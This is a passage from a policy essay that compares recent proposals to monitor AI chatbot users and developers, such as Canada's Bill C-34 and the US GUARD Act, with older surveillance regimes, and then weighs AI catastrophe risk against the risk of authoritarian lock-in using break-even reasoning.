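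The Government of Canada (2026) introduced its own response on 10 June as part of a large online safety bill, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34). Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that their products produce harmful content or behave harmfully, and publish their criteria for reporting users who intend to hurt someone. *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, a guide by the law firm Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer, explains that they would also have to give users in crisis a way to talk to a human. A company can hardly do that without a program that scans messages for signs of crisis.

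British Columbia had asked for a duty to report violent content to the police, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the bill didn't contain one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that companies will act as if they had this duty, because the bill's duties are vague and fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, which makes it safest to monitor more conversations and report more of them.

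This incentive seems real, although publishing the thresholds would weaken it slightly. Users who know when a company calls the police can choose another service, and journalists can ask why the threshold has moved. Outsiders could do neither in June 2025. In *Everything All At Once* (2026), the legal scholar Michael Geist calls the bill, the government's third attempt at a law on online harms, a risky "trust us" bet. The bill was at first reading in June, shortly before Parliament rose for the summer, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* (2026).

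### Checking everyone's age

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would require the widest identity check of any of these proposals. Senators including Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October. Its main aim was to protect children by keeping anyone under 18 away from AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend, a partner or a therapist.

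To identify children, though, the original bill would have required companies to check adults' ages too. Every chatbot user in the United States would have needed an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts until their owners proved their age with an official document or an equally reliable method. Typing in a date of birth wouldn't have been enough. Companies would have had to repeat the checks periodically. They could have kept the data only as long as they needed it, and couldn't have sold or shared it.

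That would have been broad monitoring, and it would have applied regardless of how powerful a model was. The same rule would have covered a weak algebra chatbot and Fable 5. Patrick Bos of NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, warned that the stored documents would become "honeypots" for hackers.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 22 votes to none on 30 April 2026. The version it sent to the full Senate in May requires an account and an age check only for people who use AI companions. A company can rely on a check that a bank, an app store or a phone maker has already done, so fewer businesses would need to collect passports. Some news coverage nevertheless treated the vote as one for universal checks. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026), for example, said that every American who wanted to use a chatbot might soon have to prove their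 identity.

How many people the narrower version would cover depends on what counts as a companion. The new definition includes a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship and takes part in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A chatbot that plays the user's girlfriend obviously qualifies. A general assistant might also qualify if it remembers a conversation about a user's divorce and later asks how things are going. If courts read the definition that way, the largest chatbot companies would either check every user's age or make their chatbots less warm. Civil liberties groups still called the language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

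Congress also had milder options. In August, another Senate committee approved a package of child-safety bills that would require AI companies to offer "family accounts", which let parents manage how their children use chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The House had passed a weaker version in June. Family accounts would identify only the families that choose to use them, and would do much less for a child who lies about being an adult than for one whose parents set up an account.

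The monitoring proposed in the GUARD Act shrank a great deal in six months, with unanimous support, before the act became law. This is mildly encouraging for people who fear that monitoring proposals only ever expand.

### Which worries led to monitoring of users

The chip rule and the state laws on frontier models came from fears about weapons and catastrophes, and they do not involve ordinary users. The measures that do involve users were adopted for more varied reasons.

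| Measure | Who was behind it | What it means for users | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention | Anthropic | The company stores business customers' messages | Hacking and biological misuse |
| Order of 12 June | US government | Nationality checks, if the models had stayed on | Hacking and foreign intelligence |
| Conditions of 30 June | US government and Anthropic | Reports of malicious activity | Hacking |
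| Identity checks | Anthropic | Some users show a document and a selfie | Under-age use and abuse |
| New police referral criteria | OpenAI, then pressed by Canada | The police hear about more people | Violent attacks |
| Bill C-34 | Canadian government | Services look for users in crisis | Self-harm and violence |
| GUARD Act | US senators | Age checks, first for everyone and then for users of companions | Harm to children |

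Four of the seven respond to harms people were already suffering. The other three respond to what a very capable model might help someone do, and Anthropic itself chose one of those three as a condition for selling its model. The table includes no law on catastrophic risk. On a simple count, present harms have led to more monitoring of users than catastrophic risks have, and a company's own release conditions come third.

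The count gives equal weight to a selfie check for a few users and a passport check for everyone. In the two largest cases, the measures could have led to identity checks on most users of a major chatbot: the original GUARD Act, which was about children, and the order of 12 June, which was about national security. Neither led to checks on everyone, but the security order came closer because it was in force and the company avoided the checks only by closing the service. Someone who expects restrictions on powerful AI to lead to surveillance can fairly cite that order.

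Both rules allow some people to use a product and forbid it to others. A company that has to keep out foreigners or children must learn something about everyone who tries to use its product. California's law and the January chip rule don't sort the public this way. The effect on privacy seems to depend more on the kind of rule than on the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. A catastrophic-risk rule that let only approved people use strong models would probably intrude on ordinary users' privacy as much as an age check does.

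Still, seven cases are weak evidence. They come from two countries and two companies over about a year and a half, and the list includes only monitoring that made the news. Moving one case to another column would change the result, and several could move. Hacking with AI was a present harm by the autumn of 2026, when the British authorities saw a marked rise in it, so the retention rule might belong with the age checks. The rule might also be partly the government's. Anthropic says it had been working closely with officials on the June executive order since about late April, so it chose its retention policy while those officials were deciding how to treat models like Fable.

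Another reason present harms would come first is that they have victims. Ministers in Ottawa summoned OpenAI because eight people had died. No AI disaster on the scale that California's law describes has yet put the same pressure on legislators. If one happened, they might well ask for identity checks and stored messages within a week, and the count would soon change.

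## Whether monitoring regimes grow beyond their purpose

The AI rules of 2025 and 2026 are too new to show how monitoring changes over decades, so both sides argue from older industries. Supporters of restriction cite the monitoring of Xanax and uranium, while critics cite American bank reports and telephone records. All of these regimes have lasted long enough to compare who was monitored at the start with who is monitored now.

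### Bank reports

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to report information about their customers to the government. Under Treasury rules from 1972, a bank must file a currency transaction report when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. That threshold was more than a typical American household earned in a year at the time, according to Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*, so few families would have triggered a report.

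The threshold for reporting cash transactions is still $10,000. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, calculates that it would have risen to about $72,880 by 2023 with inflation. The adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014.

Officials also expanded the rules deliberately. In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up a customer's transactions over the day, because people were splitting large deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. In 1992 Congress authorised suspicious-activity reports, which a bank files when it suspects a crime and must keep secret from the customer. The Treasury kept the older currency reports almost unchanged, although the two kinds overlap. Casinos and money-transfer businesses must also file. The currency report form now has 57 fields, including an optional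 one for gender that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use.

About 335,000 banks and other businesses filed reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. They filed 21.5 million currency reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, the latter at a rate of about 13,000 a day. Officials at 464 agencies, including local police forces, can search the database directly. These officials and the federal agencies that search it through their own systems ran almost 64 million searches that year.

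Most of the currency reports go unread. GAO found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to open only 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. That figure excludes reports that some agencies download to their own computers, but even counting those, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the decade's reports in 2023. Use has still grown greatly. Federal agencies looked at just over 15,000 currency reports in the year to April 1991, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1991), while law enforcement as a whole looked at about four million in 2023.

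A report nobody has read can still be useful, because police search the whole database for a name and can't know in advance which report will contain it. Criminals also avoid large deposits because they know banks must report them. But GAO estimates that 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious-activity reports instead, which seem to be more valuable. Tax investigators told FinCEN that 11.7% of their new cases began with a bank filing, and nearly nine in ten of those filings were suspicious-activity reports. The FBI counted 2,795 convictions of people who appeared in bank reports, though nobody knows how many of them it would have caught without the reports.

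The system has been hard to trim. Doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut currency reports by 65% and suspicious-activity reports by 21% in 2018, according to an earlier GAO audit, but police objected. Congress told the Treasury to finish reviewing the thresholds by January 2022, but the review was still unfinished in July 2024. The law firm Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) reports that FinCEN has since claimed $10 billion in savings from deregulation in fiscal 2025. Customers can do little in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the Constitution doesn't protect their privacy in records a bank holds.

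### Telephone records

The National Security Agency (NSA) started collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in late 2001 to find terrorists' contacts. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. At first the agency relied on presidential orders that lasted 30 to 45 days. In 2006 a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, began authorising the collection instead, renewing its permission about every 90 days. By then the programme covered nearly all the calls handled by certain telephone companies.

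David Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviewed the phone-records programme after Edward Snowden revealed it in June 2013. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) describes how the searches worked. One of 22 officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then look up that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of that third group. If each number had 100 contacts, a search starting from one suspect could reach up to a million numbers.

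The board found no case in which the programme had made "a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board found no sign that officials had deliberately misused the records. Medine nevertheless warned of "mission creep" and of a future government using the records to blackmail or harass people, as American officials had done with personal information in the twentieth century. Two of the five members disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme.

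In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised bulk collection. Congress then passed a law that left the records with the telephone companies and let the NSA request those connected to a suspect. This narrower programme cost over $100 million in three years, according to the oversight board, PCLOB, and its data repeatedly contained errors. The NSA shut it down in 2019. Bulk collection itself had lasted about 14 years and ended only after a leak and a lawsuit.

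The law behind bulk collection always had an expiry date. Congress postponed it twice while the programme was running, and the public didn't know to object because the government hadn't disclosed how it interpreted the law. The expiry date was a more effective check in 2015, when the public knew how the law was being used.

Surveillance can also continue after the law authorizing it expires. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans. It expired on 12 June 2026, after Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages and Democrats who distrusted President Trump's intelligence appointments had blocked an extension. But the secret court had approved another year of collection in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers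 Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) explains that agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that no one has tested whether the court's approval can outlast the law. One congressman described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". The deadline gave critics some bargaining power, and Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to real reform. But collection never stopped, which removed much of the pressure to settle the matter.

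### Whether people read less when they feel watched

Medine expected the telephone programme to make people more cautious about whom they contacted, but cited no study. Snowden's leak let researchers look for such "chilling effects", because millions of people learned about government surveillance in the same week.

In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, over 32 months spanning the June 2013 leak. Readership had been rising, but it fell abruptly that month, by roughly 20 to 30% depending on the comparison, and then kept drifting down. Less sensitive articles didn't show the same pattern.

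The timing is a weakness because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 presumably led many people to read about terrorism, and readership would have fallen somewhat afterward even without a leak. Penney also had only monthly totals for each article, so he couldn't tell who had stopped reading or why.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, examines Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Raters scored search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the Snowden leak, searches for the riskier terms fell by a few percent relative to the others. Because the study covers many terms and countries, a single news story is less likely to explain the drop. But Google publishes an index of each search's popularity, not the number of searches, and the result depends on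 how the raters judged the terms.

Together, the studies make a small chilling effect likely and a large one possible. Both measure what happened when people learned about surveillance, by which time the NSA had been collecting records for more than a decade. An AI inspection scheme announced in advance might therefore, from its first day, discourage people from asking an AI about an illness or an extremist group, even if no inspector ever read a message. Publishing exactly what inspectors can see would reduce this effect only if people believed it.

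### Prescription databases

In the early 1970s New York began to record every patient who received a prescription for the most tightly controlled legal drugs. The state collected about 100,000 prescriptions a month. In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld the system, partly because so few people could use it. 17 health department employees had access, and 24 investigators could follow up what they found. In the system's first 20 months, officials used the computer records in only two investigations of particular patients. The court accepted that some people were avoiding treatment because of the database, but thought the safeguards were good enough.

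Every state now has such a database, open to doctors and pharmacists, and many states require doctors to check it before they prescribe an opioid. Licensing boards, public insurance programmes, coroners and the police can also get access, depending on the state. The databases also cover more drugs than they once did, including sedatives like Xanax in most states.

Much of this growth had a medical purpose. A doctor who can see that a patient already takes an opioid can avoid prescribing a sedative that would make it deadly. But David Fink and colleagues (2018) reviewed 17 studies in *Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses* and found only weak evidence that the databases reduce deaths. Three of the six studies that looked at heroin found more heroin deaths afterwards, perhaps because people who could no longer get pills switched to heroin.

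Monitoring can also change what doctors do. When New York extended its special prescription forms to Xanax and related sedatives in 1989, use among patients on public insurance fell by more than half, as Anita Wagner and colleagues reported in 2007. Hip fractures did not become less common, even though these drugs can cause them by making older people fall. Some patients who stopped getting the sedatives probably needed them.

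Police access has led to at least one notorious search. In 2013 a Utah detective investigating the theft of painkillers from ambulances used the state's prescription database to look up all 480 employees of a fire service, without a warrant. Prosecutors charged two of them with prescription offences and later dropped the cases. Utah then changed its law to require a warrant. The search was related to the database's purpose, since the state had built it to control drugs and the detective was investigating a drug theft, but nearly all of the 480 people had their records searched only because of where they worked.

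### Nuclear and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. In 2024 it carried out over 3,000 inspections and other checks at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its inspectors count fuel, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the operators' records.

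The IAEA's inspection system has grown, mainly because it missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Inspectors discovered the programme after the Gulf War of 1991 and found that Iraq had been running part of it at sites they had been visiting. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By June 2025, 191 states had basic agreements in force with the IAEA, and 144 of them also had the protocol. The EU said in June 2026 that the protocol lets inspectors look for undeclared material and activities as well as check what a country has declared.

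Even this larger system of nuclear inspections covers only places and materials. Intelligence agencies, which aren't bound by its rules, do some of the hardest work. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and somebody must have watched those scientists closely first. If the surveillance and killings count as part of stopping nuclear weapons, arms control looks much harsher than a list of inspected buildings suggests.

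Nuclear inspectors have avoided monitoring ordinary people, but they also depend on governments to let them in, and without access they can lose track of the material they are there to monitor. In June 2026, the head of the IAEA reported that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian facilities attacked in June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). The agency could therefore reach no conclusion about Iran's previously declared material, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government (2026).

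Chemical weapons inspections reach much further into ordinary industry. Operators may have to declare a plant if it produced more than 200 tonnes of certain common organic chemicals in the previous year. Britain's declarations use information from companies, universities and government bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. They cover chemicals, not the people who buy the finished goods. The encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* puts the inspectorate's 2020 budget at about €71 million.

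Under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), governments destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared, according to Ouvry, which makes protective suits. That total excludes undeclared weapons, and Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year, but it planned 200 in each of 2024 and 2025. This is the clearest case here of a monitoring regime shrinking without a scandal.

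### Why some regimes grew and others didn't

| Regime | Who holds or supplies the information | What it is about | Openness | Expiry date | Role of courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reports | About 335,000 businesses | Named customers | Public rules, secret suspicions | None | Allowed it |
| Telephone records | A few companies | Nearly everyone who made a call | Secret until 2013 | Yes, postponed twice | A secret court approved it, an open one ruled against it |
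| Prescription databases | Pharmacies | Named patients | Public rules | Usually none | Allowed it, with safeguards |
| Arms inspections | States and industrial sites | Materials and equipment | Public treaties, confidential details | Usually none | Little |

The number of businesses a regime regulates is a poor guide to how many people it watches. The NSA needed only a few telephone companies to get records on most of the country, while arms inspectors deal with well over a thousand sites and learn almost nothing about the public. Whether the records are about people matters much more. Almost any investigator can use a list of named customers or patients, so more agencies ask to search it. Few people other than nuclear inspectors have a use for a fuel rod's serial number.

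Who pays also seems to affect whether monitoring grows. When the Treasury adds a field to a form, banks bear most of the cost. If the chemical weapons inspectorate wants another 40 inspections, it has to ask its member states for the money. Those states would also be the ones inspected, and they have good reason to protect their industrial secrets. A bank's customers have no comparable say over what the bank reports about them.

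Secrecy helped the telephone programme survive for years even though it produced little, and publicity helped to end it. But bank reporting and prescription databases grew openly, under published laws. Openness lets people object but doesn't guarantee that they will. Courts were about as unreliable, since one approved the telephone programme and another ruled against it. An expiry date did little when officials could continue under other authority.

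Four cases can't establish any of this firmly. They were chosen because they are well known and differ in how much they grew, so they can't show how often monitoring regimes grow in general. People are also more likely to remember a regime that expanded than one that a ministry quietly abandoned. Three of the four are American. The only one that mostly left people alone is also the only one based on treaties between states, so we can't separate the effect of monitoring materials from that of having rival governments write the rules. The best-supported lesson is that searchable records about people tend to attract new users.

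### What this suggests for AI

Chip monitoring looks most like arms control when inspectors check only serial numbers, buildings and the size of training runs. It would probably still grow within the industry, especially if inspectors discovered a secret data centre, as happened with Iraq's weapons programme. It could also grow the way bank reporting did, with a fixed threshold covering more cases over time. MIRI's draft treaty would require inspections above 16 H100-equivalents. If computing power kept getting cheaper at its recent rate, that much hardware would fall in price from about $640,000 to about $12,000 in ten years. A government worried about better algorithms would be reluctant to raise the threshold, so the rule would gradually reach small businesses and hobbyists.

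Taps that can copy messages are more comparable to the collection of telephone records. The number of inspected sites, a few hundred, would badly understate how many people were exposed, just as the number of telephone companies would have in 2001.

Monitoring of developers could stay within its purpose or grow beyond it. A report on how a model behaved in a test resembles a chemical declaration, while an incident report that names the customer resembles a suspicious-activity report. Anthropic's June 2026 promise to report "malicious activity" could lead to the second kind of reporting.

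User monitoring has the worst precedents. American banks file about 14 suspicious-activity reports a year for every 1,000 people in the country. If AI companies filed reports at the same rate for a billion users, governments would receive about 14 million a year, many of them quoting private conversations. AI companies might report far less, since banks have been filing for decades and face heavy penalties if they don't. But once a database of these reports existed, police investigating a fraud or a threat related to a divorce would want to search it too, often for good reasons.

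Once most people used AI, a database of its users would cover nearly everyone, so population monitoring could follow without a new law on AI. The way to prevent this is to keep the records from accumulating. The oversight board wanted the government to delete the telephone records as well as stop collecting them, and Section 702 shows why an AI law should be equally specific. An expiry clause would need to cancel existing permissions, stop data collection and erase the stored data, or the monitoring could continue after the restriction ended.

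## How to weigh a cost now against a harm that may never come

Bank reports and telephone records show that monitoring can expand beyond its original purpose, but a government still has to decide how much of that risk to accept to prevent an AI catastrophe. Neither the catastrophe nor a surveillance state is certain, while other costs are, such as the time companies spend with inspectors. To weigh them, a government needs at least a rough idea of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.

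### A formula and a worked case

In its simplest form, the comparison favours restricting AI if:

(fall in the chance of catastrophe × its badness) > (rise in the chance of lock-in × its badness) + certain costs

Lock-in means a political order, such as a dictatorship, that nobody can undo. Restricting AI would certainly have drawbacks, including inspections, less privacy from the first day for anyone being monitored, and the loss of useful products.

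Suppose a catastrophe has a badness of 100, lock-in has a badness of 80, and the costs a restriction is sure to impose come to 0.2. The restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, so its benefit is 0.01 × 100, or 1. With the restriction in place, the chance of lock-in is 3%. If we assume that chance would be zero without it, the restriction's expected cost is 0.03 × 80 + 0.2, or 2.6, and the government should reject it.

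But unrestricted AI could also help a dictator take over. If the chance of lock-in would be 2.5% without the restriction, the restriction adds only half a percentage point. Its total expected harm is 0.005 × 80 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the government should accept it. The restriction breaks even if it raises the chance of lock-in by one percentage point, because 0.01 × 80 + 0.2 = 1.

The restriction, the inspectors and the 3% risk are the same in both cases. So two people could agree about everything Plan A would do and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

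The badness figures are just as open to argument. The expert who compared AI chips with uranium thinks permanent authoritarian rule might be worse than extinction. If lock-in had a badness of 200, the break-even rise would fall from 1 point to 0.4 points.

The costs of restricting AI that are treated as certain are also partly uncertain. If a catastrophe counts as 100 and means the death of all eight billion people now alive, a cost of 0.2 is as bad as 16 million deaths. Paperwork at chip factories will never do that much harm, but a delay in medical research might. About 60 million people die every year. If better AI would have saved a quarter of them, delaying it by one year would lead to about 15 million more deaths. That assumption about AI is a forecast, no more certain than the forecasts of catastrophe.

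The reduction in the risk of catastrophe also has to last. A five-year pause that only delays a disaster from 2032 to 2037 gives everyone five more years of life, which is worth a lot, but much less than preventing the disaster.

### Working backwards from the cost

Homeland security officials have a similar problem. The White House tells American agencies to compare the benefits of a proposed regulation with its costs, but nobody knows how many terrorist attacks a new rule will prevent. So analysts often use break-even analysis, in which they calculate how much good the rule would have to do to be worth its cost.

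LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, calculated how much a proposed rule would have to reduce losses from terrorism to pay for itself. The rule concerned which documents people must show when they enter the United States by land from elsewhere in the Americas. The paper estimated that terrorism would cost the country $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion in an average year and that the rule would have to reduce that loss by 7 to 13%, which implies that the rule would cost about $350 million a year. If the true risk was half as large, the rule would have to prevent 14 to 26% of the loss, and if it was twice as large, 3.5 to 6.6%.

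An official can use these figures without knowing how well the rule would work. Someone who doubts that document checks could prevent even 5 percent of all terrorism should vote against the rule under nearly any of these assumptions. But the method depends on guesswork, because the loss estimate came from an insurance industry model that relies on experts to judge how likely attacks are. The estimate also left out government workers and indirect economic damage. LaTourrette and Willis acknowledge that a break-even analysis shows how much a rule needs to achieve but doesn't predict whether it will.

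Analysts can also work out how many attacks would have to take place to justify an expense, an approach Slate describes. According to the Mercatus Center, a think tank that grades the government's analyses, the Transportation Security Administration did this for four attack scenarios when it proposed a rule. LaTourrette and Willis prefer to estimate the risk from all attacks together, because terrorists who find one target well guarded may choose another. Similarly, a cap on AI training enforced only in large data centres could push some developers into smaller ones, so its benefit is the fall in total risk, not the number of large training runs it stops.

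A government can do the same calculation for each kind of AI monitoring. Using the badness figures above, a register of chips with a cost of 0.01 and no effect on the chance of lock-in is worth having if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. A system of taps that can copy messages, with a cost of 0.2 and a half-point increase in the chance of lock-in, would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.6 points, sixty times as much. The inputs are invented, but a person who has no idea whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 10% could still reasonably support the register and oppose the taps.

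Governments may not weigh present costs against possible harms at all. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, a 2009 paper, found that security rules had largely not undergone the analysis that US agencies must do for other major regulations. The US government increasingly treats AI as a security matter, and its June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect before other agencies had reviewed it.

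In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart argue that avoiding overreaction is by far the most cost-effective way to counter terrorism. This is good advice when the harm is limited, as it would have been if the 2010 Times Square car bomb had gone off. It is harder to apply to AI, because people disagree about whether the harm has any limit.

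### Precaution in both directions

The precautionary principle is supposed to help when the probabilities are unknown. Its strictest version, as Winter and Bullock describe it, requires anyone who wants to do something that might endanger the public to prove first that it is safe. Under that rule, nobody could train a much more powerful AI model, because nobody knows how to prove that one is safe.

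The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Applied to AI, it would forbid releasing a new model, since the developer can't prove that the model will never cause a catastrophe, and it would also forbid a government inspection system, since no government can prove that a future ruler won't abuse it. People who appeal to precaution usually have only one of these dangers in mind.

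Winter and Bullock reject the strict version for a similar reason, that it ignores the harm regulation might do. They are more sympathetic to the European Union's version, which counts the costs of both regulating and failing to regulate. But that version uses the same formula and needs the same missing numbers.

Some scholars would apply the principle only to the worst catastrophes. If extinction is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary loss. Winter and Bullock reply that AI's benefits might be infinite too, since it could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. A permanent dictatorship might also count as infinitely bad. Both sides of the comparison would then be infinite, and it would give no answer.

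Winter and Bullock prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is true, but it is weak evidence about the worst cases, because if an earlier invention had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be around to record it.

### Steps that can be undone

A government that can't tell which mistake is more likely can at least try to make mistakes it can correct. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is dangerous. A full restriction brings a benefit of 3 if it is and none if it isn't, and costs 1.2 either way. Restricting AI now then has an expected benefit of 1.5, for a net gain of 0.3.

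It could instead spend 0.1 on tests, expert staff and a chip register, wait for better evidence, and restrict AI only if the danger proves real. It would then gain 1.8 half the time, so its expected gain is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Waiting is much better in this example, but restricting now would be better if the delay destroyed more than a third of the restriction's benefit.

Delay could easily make it impossible to restrict AI later. A company might publish a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can recall, or chips might spread to more owners than inspectors could visit. Peter Barnett wants governments to act early for this reason. A government might also wait for years without getting clear evidence. So the case for waiting depends on whether anyone is collecting the evidence and whether governments could still restrict AI after the wait.

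Monitoring can be hard to undo too. Winter and Bullock say regulatory systems are harder to change than people tend to expect. They also warn against writing detailed rules too soon. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its best system. One remedy they suggest is a rule that takes effect only if a specified event happens, such as a model passing a test of dangerous abilities. Until then, this approach would require testing models but not monitoring the public.

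Scott Alexander's view is closer to this approach than his critics might expect. Some people think Plan A is too restrictive until the risks are clearer, and he replies in Astral Codex Ten that nobody expects governments to adopt it before then. In the scenario, the plan isn't politically possible until 2028 or 2029. Before that, he wants only "low-risk, reversible steps" that would let governments act decisively later.

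That is a sensible order, but the later steps are harder to reverse than the early ones. Once both governments can halt the chips that the economy runs on, neither will want to give up that power first. A chip register can also make the rest of the plan easier to adopt. Alexander sees this as the register's purpose, but it also gives a critic reason to count some of the later risk of lock-in against the register.

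### Whether the risk estimates mean anything

All of these calculations need an estimate of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore existing estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers. People have looked for similar cases for AI, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but none shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes replace past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can use thousands of small impacts to work out how often a very large one should hit the Earth. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the outcome depends on inventions and politics.

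That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade each other and mostly failed. Suppose a restriction would remove a third of the risk each group estimated by 2100. With the badness figures and certain costs from the first worked case, the two groups' estimates lead to very different decisions.

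| Estimated chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Fall in risk | Largest acceptable rise in the chance of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | 4 points | 4.75 points |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 1 point | 1 point |
| 1% (upper quartile of superforecasters) | 0.33 points | 0.17 points |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 0.13 points | None |
| 0.25% (lower quartile of AI experts) | 0.08 points | None |

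If either of the last two estimates is right, the restriction isn't worth its certain losses, even if it doesn't raise the chance of dictatorship. A government could justify almost any policy it wanted by choosing whose estimate to believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first was better. Their calculation assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both equally, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Nobody makes that many forecasts either, so track records still couldn't settle the disagreement.

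Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring methods also penalize forecasters far more for calling a disaster impossible than for overstating its chance. These are plausible reasons to lower the figures, but they don't show by how much.

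They also argue that a liberal democracy can't legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The government would have to explain to someone who depends on open models why they should give them up, and citing a forecaster's 3% estimate of the risk wouldn't count as an explanation. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably make extinction more likely.

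Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog that published the essay, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. This is a good reply, because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would backfire is itself a forecast about unprecedented events and needs as much support as the forecasts they criticise.

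The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability describes how strongly someone believes something and doesn't need a record of similar events. This misses their main point. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments using these particular ones to justify coercion.

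Wide disagreement about the risk also doesn't make it low. Someone who gives the median expert and the median superforecaster an even chance of being right ends up with a risk of about 1.7%. The same restriction would then be worth adopting if it raised the chance of lock-in by less than about 0.45 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts makes them more accurate, because most forecasters might share the same biases. They also object to treating extinction as so bad that preventing it comes first, however small the risk. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is enough reason to believe in God.

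Another commenter on the essay raised a problem for everyone in this dispute. Policymakers need to know how much a restriction would change the risk, not just how large the risk is. That means comparing the restriction with doing nothing, which is harder to define for AI than for asteroids because companies make their products more controllable anyway in order to sell them. The one-third reduction in the table is therefore at least as doubtful as the forecasts beside it.

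### "Concrete" costs and "speculative" benefits

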